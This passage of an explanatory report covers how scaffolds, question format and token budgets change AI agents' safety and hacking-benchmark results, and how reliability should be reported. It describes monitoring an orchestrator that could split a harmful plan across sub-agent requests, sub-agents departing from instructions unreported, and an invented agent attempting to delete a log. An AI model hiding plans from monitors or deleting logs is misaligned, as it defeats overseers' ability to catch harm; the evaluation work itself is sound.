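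Pramod and colleagues suggest monitoring the orchestrator, since its record contains every request it sends out. With 30 calls, rereading that record at every step takes only about 230,000 tokens. Monitoring the orchestrator would expose a harmful plan it had split across requests, but not a sub-agent that departs from its instructions without reporting it. To catch that, the monitor also has to read the sub-agent's actions.

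## How safety tests depend on the scaffold and the budget

Builders often rely on the safety scores that developers publish for a model when deciding whether to deploy an agent. Most of those scores come from testing the bare model, which answers each question in a single call. The shop's repair agent runs the same model inside a scaffold that calls it up to 2,000 times. The agent's score on a safety test may differ from the published score even if the model is unchanged.

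### The same questions with and without a scaffold

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested how far such scores carry over. It compared the February 2026 versions of six leading models on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias in answers about short passages, some of which leave the answer open. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A set of opinion questions measures sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users to please them. The fourth benchmark combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

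The models answered up to 2,617 questions in each of four ways. In a direct call, the model just answered the question. In a tool-use loop, it could reason, use a simple tool such as a calculator and look at the result, for up to five rounds. In the critic scaffold, a second instance of the model criticised the answer, and the first instance could revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question among separate workers, and a final call combined their answers. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

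| Method | Safe answers, all benchmarks | Change from direct call | TruthfulQA | Sycophancy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9% | | 83.5% | 33.8% |
| Tool-use loop | 75.1% | −0.8 points | 84.4% | 34.1% |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points | 87.6% | 36.0% |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | 64.2% | 34.2% |

Gringras decided in advance to treat differences under 2 points as negligible, and the tool-use loop and the critic stayed within that margin. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

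The two small differences are only weakly reassuring. The tool-use scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in 24% of the runs with step records. The other runs were single calls with a longer prompt. The critic's average difference is small because two large effects nearly cancel out. The critic raised the TruthfulQA score by 4 points but cut accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions whose passage contained the answer.

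### Why map-reduce lost points

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split the question. Gringras traced 150 questions through the scaffold and found signs of answer options in half of them at the start, but in at most five at any one worker. A worker asked to summarise what a passage says about two people, for example, isn't told that "cannot be determined" is a permitted answer. The final call received the original question with its options, but it also received the workers' misguided answers.

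To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

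The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for most of the models, though adding them also changed the workers' prompts in other ways. In a small comparison using one model and 50 BBQ questions, a map-reduce chain from the software framework LangChain that shows workers the original question lost only 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28.

Agents rarely choose between lettered options in real use, so the 7.3-point loss is poor evidence that map-reduce makes a model more dangerous. But a scaffold that drops answer options can drop instructions in the same way, such as a rule about refunds. Gringras recommends that auditors check what share of the safety instructions reaches the last worker.

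A follow-up experiment used four calls for every scaffolded answer and changed only the wording of the instructions. With neutral instructions, BBQ accuracy stayed within 4 points of a direct answer for all six models. With instructions to hunt aggressively for bias, it fell by 2 to 22 points, mostly because models answered "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer. Similar instructions to hunt for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores by up to 19 points. The number of calls sometimes mattered too, as four neutral calls raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 10 points. Overall, these results give a builder who adds three review calls more reason to worry about their wording than their number.

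### Question format

Gringras also asked five of the models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The last row of the table below is a test of general knowledge, included for comparison.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open question | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
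| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Changing the question format therefore moved safety scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, and two of those three differences are nearly as large as the whole map-reduce effect. Some of the difference may come from the grading, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones. Either way, a buyer comparing two models on sycophancy could reach opposite conclusions depending on the format, since GPT-5.2 scored 57% to Opus 4.6's 42% on multiple-choice questions but 60% to Opus 4.6's 75% on open ones.

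The grading method can also produce false results. Gringras rescored some answers with a program that detects refusals by searching for keywords. Relying on this program would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

### Models that moved in opposite directions

On the sycophancy test, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2% and Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

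The sub-questions offer a possible explanation. Each question came with a description of the user, often including political views. When the sub-questions repeated the user's views or values, 75% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60% when they did not. Opus repeated them in half of its runs and Llama 4 in a quarter. Gringras found this pattern only after seeing the results, and it doesn't prove that repeating these details caused the sycophancy. Llama 4 also started so low that it could not fall much further.

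The combined refusal test shows a change closer to real harm. Map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points, partly because models refused fewer harmless requests. But the higher average obscures a drop in Llama 4's refusal rate for dangerous requests, from 94.4% to 83.2%.

For scaffolds that pass on the whole question, the direct score predicted the average across models fairly well, but not how a particular model's score would change on a particular test. Gringras estimates the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether such a score is useful.

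The results are weak evidence about the shop's 2,000 calls. The scaffolds used only a handful of calls per question, and the benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal in the answers. In these tests, agents couldn't delete files or issue refunds. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, though map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points when the analysis left Opus out. If scores on such simple questions depend this much on the setup, developers have little reason to assume that scores on tests for deception or dangerous knowledge don't. Nobody has yet run the same comparison on those tests.

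### When the budget decides the result

A test can also miss a dangerous ability because it stops the agent too soon. Testers usually cap the tokens or steps an agent may use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, and the security company Irregular raised those caps on AISI's own hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, older models gained little from a larger budget, but models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual amount. For about 8% of the tasks, agents succeeded only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

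The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which could change a judgement about whether the model is dangerous. That is about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings. If the model's price fell by three quarters, the same money would buy four times as many tokens, or two more doublings, and add about 11 points. A reported success rate of 5% would then be out of date even though the model hadn't changed.

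Prices rarely fall that far for a model already on sale. Zhang and colleagues found that prices for existing models fall 14% a year. At that rate, it would take about 20 years before the money that now buys 2.5 million tokens could buy 50 million. In practice, a low cap makes a test misleading from the start, because almost any attacker can already afford 50 million tokens. AISI's runs of that length cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Falling prices matter more when a new model offers last year's abilities at a thirteenth of the cost, because users can then afford to run it for far longer than anyone ran the original in testing.

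AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes later tests, which estimated the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about two hours of expert work to about 14 hours. Progress over the past year also looked about 60% faster at the higher cap. On the software and hacking tasks AISI examined, the tokens an agent needed rose almost in proportion to the time a person would take. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those may matter most for safety. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode, which asks agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

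| Test | Change in budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Task length at 80% success rises from about 2 to 14 hours |
| AISI's simulated networks | 10 million to 100 million | Up to 59% better performance |
| "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours | At least 30 million needed | No model finishes with less |
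| HealthBench, medical questions | Far above the usual budget | No further gain |

AISI points out that running the agent in the attacks on simulated networks took no special skill, so anyone who can pay for more tokens can get the improvement.

HealthBench is an exception. AISI thinks that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and helps little where feedback is weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, allowing up to 999 submissions per run, and also drew on AISI's hacking results. In one condition, the scaffold told the agent whether each submission was correct. Many ordinary users don't get that feedback, so those results may overstate how much extra tokens would help them. Hackers usually do get it, because a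 successful break-in is easy to recognise.

Gains also shrink at high budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept finding better solutions as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but beyond a certain point each tenfold increase brought a smaller improvement than the last. METR (2026) notes in a review of ways to measure ability that testing at one budget is enough if scores have stopped rising with budget. If scores are still rising when the test ends, the final score is only a lower bound.

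AISI still caps its regular comparisons at 2.5 million tokens because without a cap the newest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A low cap is fine for ranking models but becomes a problem when somebody reads the result as the most a model can do.

### What this means for regulation

Laws that single out powerful models often identify them by the computation used in training. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's law sets it at 10²⁶. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that heavy use of inference weakens these rules. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations falls below both thresholds, but with 10,000 times as much inference it might perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

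Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference is equivalent to 3 to 10 times more training computation. By that estimate, ten thousand times more inference would be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times more training computation, so the thousandfold gain in the example is plausible. But the example assumes that performance keeps improving over that whole range, and gains have often levelled off after a few tenfold increases in inference.

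Few people could afford 100,000 times the usual inference on every task, but someone planning a single attack needs it only once. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, that much inference costs $1,000, or $77 after prices fall by a factor of 13.

Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should drop the thresholds. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so they will probably remain the most capable. But regulators should also test what models can do with a large inference budget. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act already requires developers to take inference into account.

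### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A larger budget can also pay for several runs of the same task, and the result then depends on how the tester counts successes. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, independently, then

chance of at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success in all k runs = p^k.

Researchers use pass@k for the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs, and pass^k for the probability that it succeeds in all k. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on each of eight independent runs, it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but it will succeed every time in fewer than 2% of cases.

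On a real benchmark, p differs from task to task. The table compares two invented agents with the same average.

| Agent | One run | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, never on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Real agents fall in between. Khanal and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of customer-service tasks in a single run, but only 25% in every one of eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed only 1.9% in all eight. The model must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and failed often or always on others.

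The figure a builder needs depends on who benefits from a success. A thief who uses an agent to break into a payment system needs only one success and can ignore the failures, so a test for dangerous abilities should report the chance of at least one success. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds wants every refund to be right, so it should look at the chance of succeeding every time. Cheaper calls let both run the agent more times, which can raise the thief's chance of at least one success and lower the shop's chance of getting every refund right. The shop can use the chance of at least one success only if it has a verifier that recognises a successful attempt and can discard failed attempts before they do damage.

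Percentages also make a gain from 99% to 99.9% look trivial, although it cuts failures to a tenth. METR therefore suggests counting "nines" with the formula −log₁₀(1 − p), which gives 2 for 99% and 3 for 99.9%.

### Measuring reliability

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve measures of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They used these measures to evaluate 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of general research tasks, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Each model ran every task five times.

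**Consistency** is how far repeated runs of a task agree. For outcomes, the score is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if every task succeeds half the time. The two agents in the table above would score 0.04 and 1. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the measure is useful only beside the success rate. It also needs enough runs, since with five runs per task an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Other consistency measures compare the actions that agents take and the resources they use.

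**Robustness** is the success rate under a disturbance divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The researchers made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of the data and reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most models still did well when tools failed or formats changed. Several did noticeably worse with reworded instructions, which is a more worrying weakness for an agent that takes requests from the public.

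**Predictability** concerns whether an agent knows when it is likely to have failed. After each task, the agent states its confidence c, from 0 to 1. With y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

1 − average of (c − y)².

Recent models' confidence levels are more realistic on average. But on GAIA, they are no better than earlier models' at distinguishing failures from successes, which the shop would need to decide which repairs a person should check.

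Safety violations on τ-bench were most often wrong charges or refunds. Newer models broke fewer rules, and a language model judge rated most violations as low or moderate in severity.

Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a builder who moves to a stronger model can't assume it will be more consistent. The evidence is limited because the researchers used one scaffold per benchmark and only 26 tasks from τ-bench. Even if the 130 τ-bench runs (five per task) had been independent and none had caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 2.3%.

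### What a test report should state

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of success against budget instead of a single score, and AISI asks testers to state their limits on tokens, steps, time and money. Gringras treats the model, its prompts and its scaffold as one system and wants each combination tested. This invented example shows how the shop might follow this advice when reporting on its repair agent.

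| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | Model and version; prompts; one orchestrator and four sub-agents; only one sub-agent can issue refunds; the refund rules reached every sub-agent |
| Budget | Up to 2,000 calls and 50 million tokens per repair; success still rising at the limit |
| Runs | 50 repairs, eight runs each; 46 repairs succeeded at least once and 31 every time |
| Worst outcomes | Three wrong refunds in 400 runs, the largest $180; one attempt to delete a log, which the scaffold blocked |

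The report should also state whether the agent knew its budget. METR points out that a person who expects to work for a week plans differently from one who has a day, and the same may be true of agents. If so, results from the first tenth of a long run can't replace a test with a tenth of the budget.

The worst outcomes need a separate entry in the report, because 99% of the runs in this example did no damage. With that entry, the forecasting methods for rare harms can estimate harms not seen in the test, but only if the report also gives the number of runs.

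With these details, the shop can tell when it has to test again. A price cut alone doesn't require a new test if the cap stays at 2,000 calls. But if the shop uses the savings to raise the cap to 26,000, or switches to a cheaper model for its summaries, it is running an untested system.
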